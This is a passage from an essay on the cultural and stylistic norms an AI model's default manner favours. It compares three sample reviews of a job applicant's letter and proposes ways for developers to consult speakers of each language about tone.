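The measure also suggests what "plain" means. Answers that sounded less human used longer words and sentences, more analytical language and fewer pronouns such as "I". On related scales, they seemed more distant and higher in status. Reference books and official reports share this style. People who read and write such prose at work will find it normal, while others may feel the assistant is talking down to them. Basil Bernstein made a similar point about schools whose explicit style suited middle-class children.

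All the data in the study were in English, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 reflects Western and particularly American norms. A model trained mainly on Japanese might score different text as human-sounding. Goddard and Wierzbicka would add that short, relevant, plain answers are themselves an Anglo ideal. A writer following that ideal in Japanese would still have to choose between a casual verb ending and a polite one.

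This failure is less serious if the company admits it. A courtroom has a manner that belongs to lawyers, but most people can learn what to expect there. Similarly, the company can say that it chose candour and brevity as defaults, explain why, and let users ask for more warmth, but it can't honestly claim that the default favours nobody.

### Three reviews of one letter

Here is how assistants built on each answer might begin their reviews for the woman in Lucknow.

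- Following the language: "Great start! I'd cut the thank-you paragraph, since hiring managers want to see results first. Then say how many people you managed and what they achieved."
- Following the user: "The letter doesn't say how many people you managed or what they achieved. At the moment it gives him no reason to interview you. Fix that before anything else."
- Using a plain standard: "The main weakness is that the letter gives neither the size of the team nor any results. The opening thanks are a matter of convention, which varies between employers."

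All three identify the missing facts. The first assistant follows American conventions because she wrote in English, and its advice to cut the paragraph may be wrong for Pune. It also puts praise before criticism, although she asked for frankness. The second does what she asked, and is the best of the three if she meant it. But people use "frank" for anything from an honest opinion to a harsh one, and she may not have wanted to hear that the manager has no reason to interview her. The third is accurate and a little cold, and gives her little help deciding about the paragraph.

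Whether the thanks help her depends mainly on the manager who will read the letter, and all three approaches leave him out. His expectations don't follow from her choice of English, her own tastes or a company's universal standard. This is why it was so useful to tell GPT-4.5 who would read the translated emails. A good assistant would ask her whether the firm is formal, or whether she has seen a letter that got someone a job there.

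A company can follow different norms for different parts of an assistant's style. It can follow each language's grammar on compulsory forms, such as honorifics, and apply a common standard to apologies, hedges and bad news. It can let each user decide how warm or blunt the assistant is with her. When she asks for a letter or email to send, the expected reader should matter most. The company must still choose a default on behalf of people who haven't said what they want.

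### Who should choose the default

AI companies currently decide whose norms their assistants should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the Spec as a document that the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. This feedback is valuable, but it comes from people who know the document exists and care enough to respond. In October, OpenAI removed most of its guidance on style, which left them less to respond to.

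Coyne's distinction between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority suggests a better division of the work. Speakers of a language know better than any company how a hedge or a compliment sounds to them, so they should supply the evidence and have a real say in the local default. The company should remain responsible for the rules on honesty, because a majority that likes flattery shouldn't be able to stop an assistant from warning someone else about her cash. A government isn't a substitute for speakers, because a ministry may want more deference from an assistant than citizens do.

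Consulting speakers properly would take several steps.

1. *Show people real alternatives.* If a model writes warm answers 95% of the time and raters see four of its answers, all four will be warm in 81% of cases (0.95⁴), so nobody can vote for reserve. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with values. Sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When they told the model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A similar instruction could ask for four different manners, though native speakers should write some of the answers themselves in case the model doesn't know a local one.
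2. *Ask enough people.* Suppose 60% of a language's speakers want praise before criticism. Two speakers chosen at random will both want the opposite 16% of the time, and the developer will take the minority's view for a consensus. With 100 speakers, the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 3.
3. *Ask what they want as well as what is proper.* In the study by Borah and colleagues, participants in Brazil and India were more willing to depart from custom themselves than they thought was socially appropriate. A survey that asked only about good manners would make these countries look more traditional than their people want to be.
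4. *Keep the disagreement and the reasons.* The dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues published has more than 2,500 sets of answers that at least ten people judged, and explanations for 44% of the choices. A developer can see from such records whether a 60–40 split divides old from young, or whether most people simply don't mind.
5. *Publish the result and let people challenge it.* A written norm, like those that NORMCRAFT produces, gives speakers something specific to correct.

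If the split is close, a developer could let the assistant ask a short question before it reviews anything personal, as in OpenAI's approved answer about recipes. Asking every time would soon become annoying, so the assistant should remember the answer and let the user change it.

The developer also has to decide whose judgments to count. Neither a panel of Hindi speakers judging Hindi answers nor a panel of Americans judging English ones would reveal much about the woman in Lucknow. The Indian participants in the five-country survey could read the answers in Hindi or English, so surveys can reach people like her. A survey of style should report their judgments of English answers separately.
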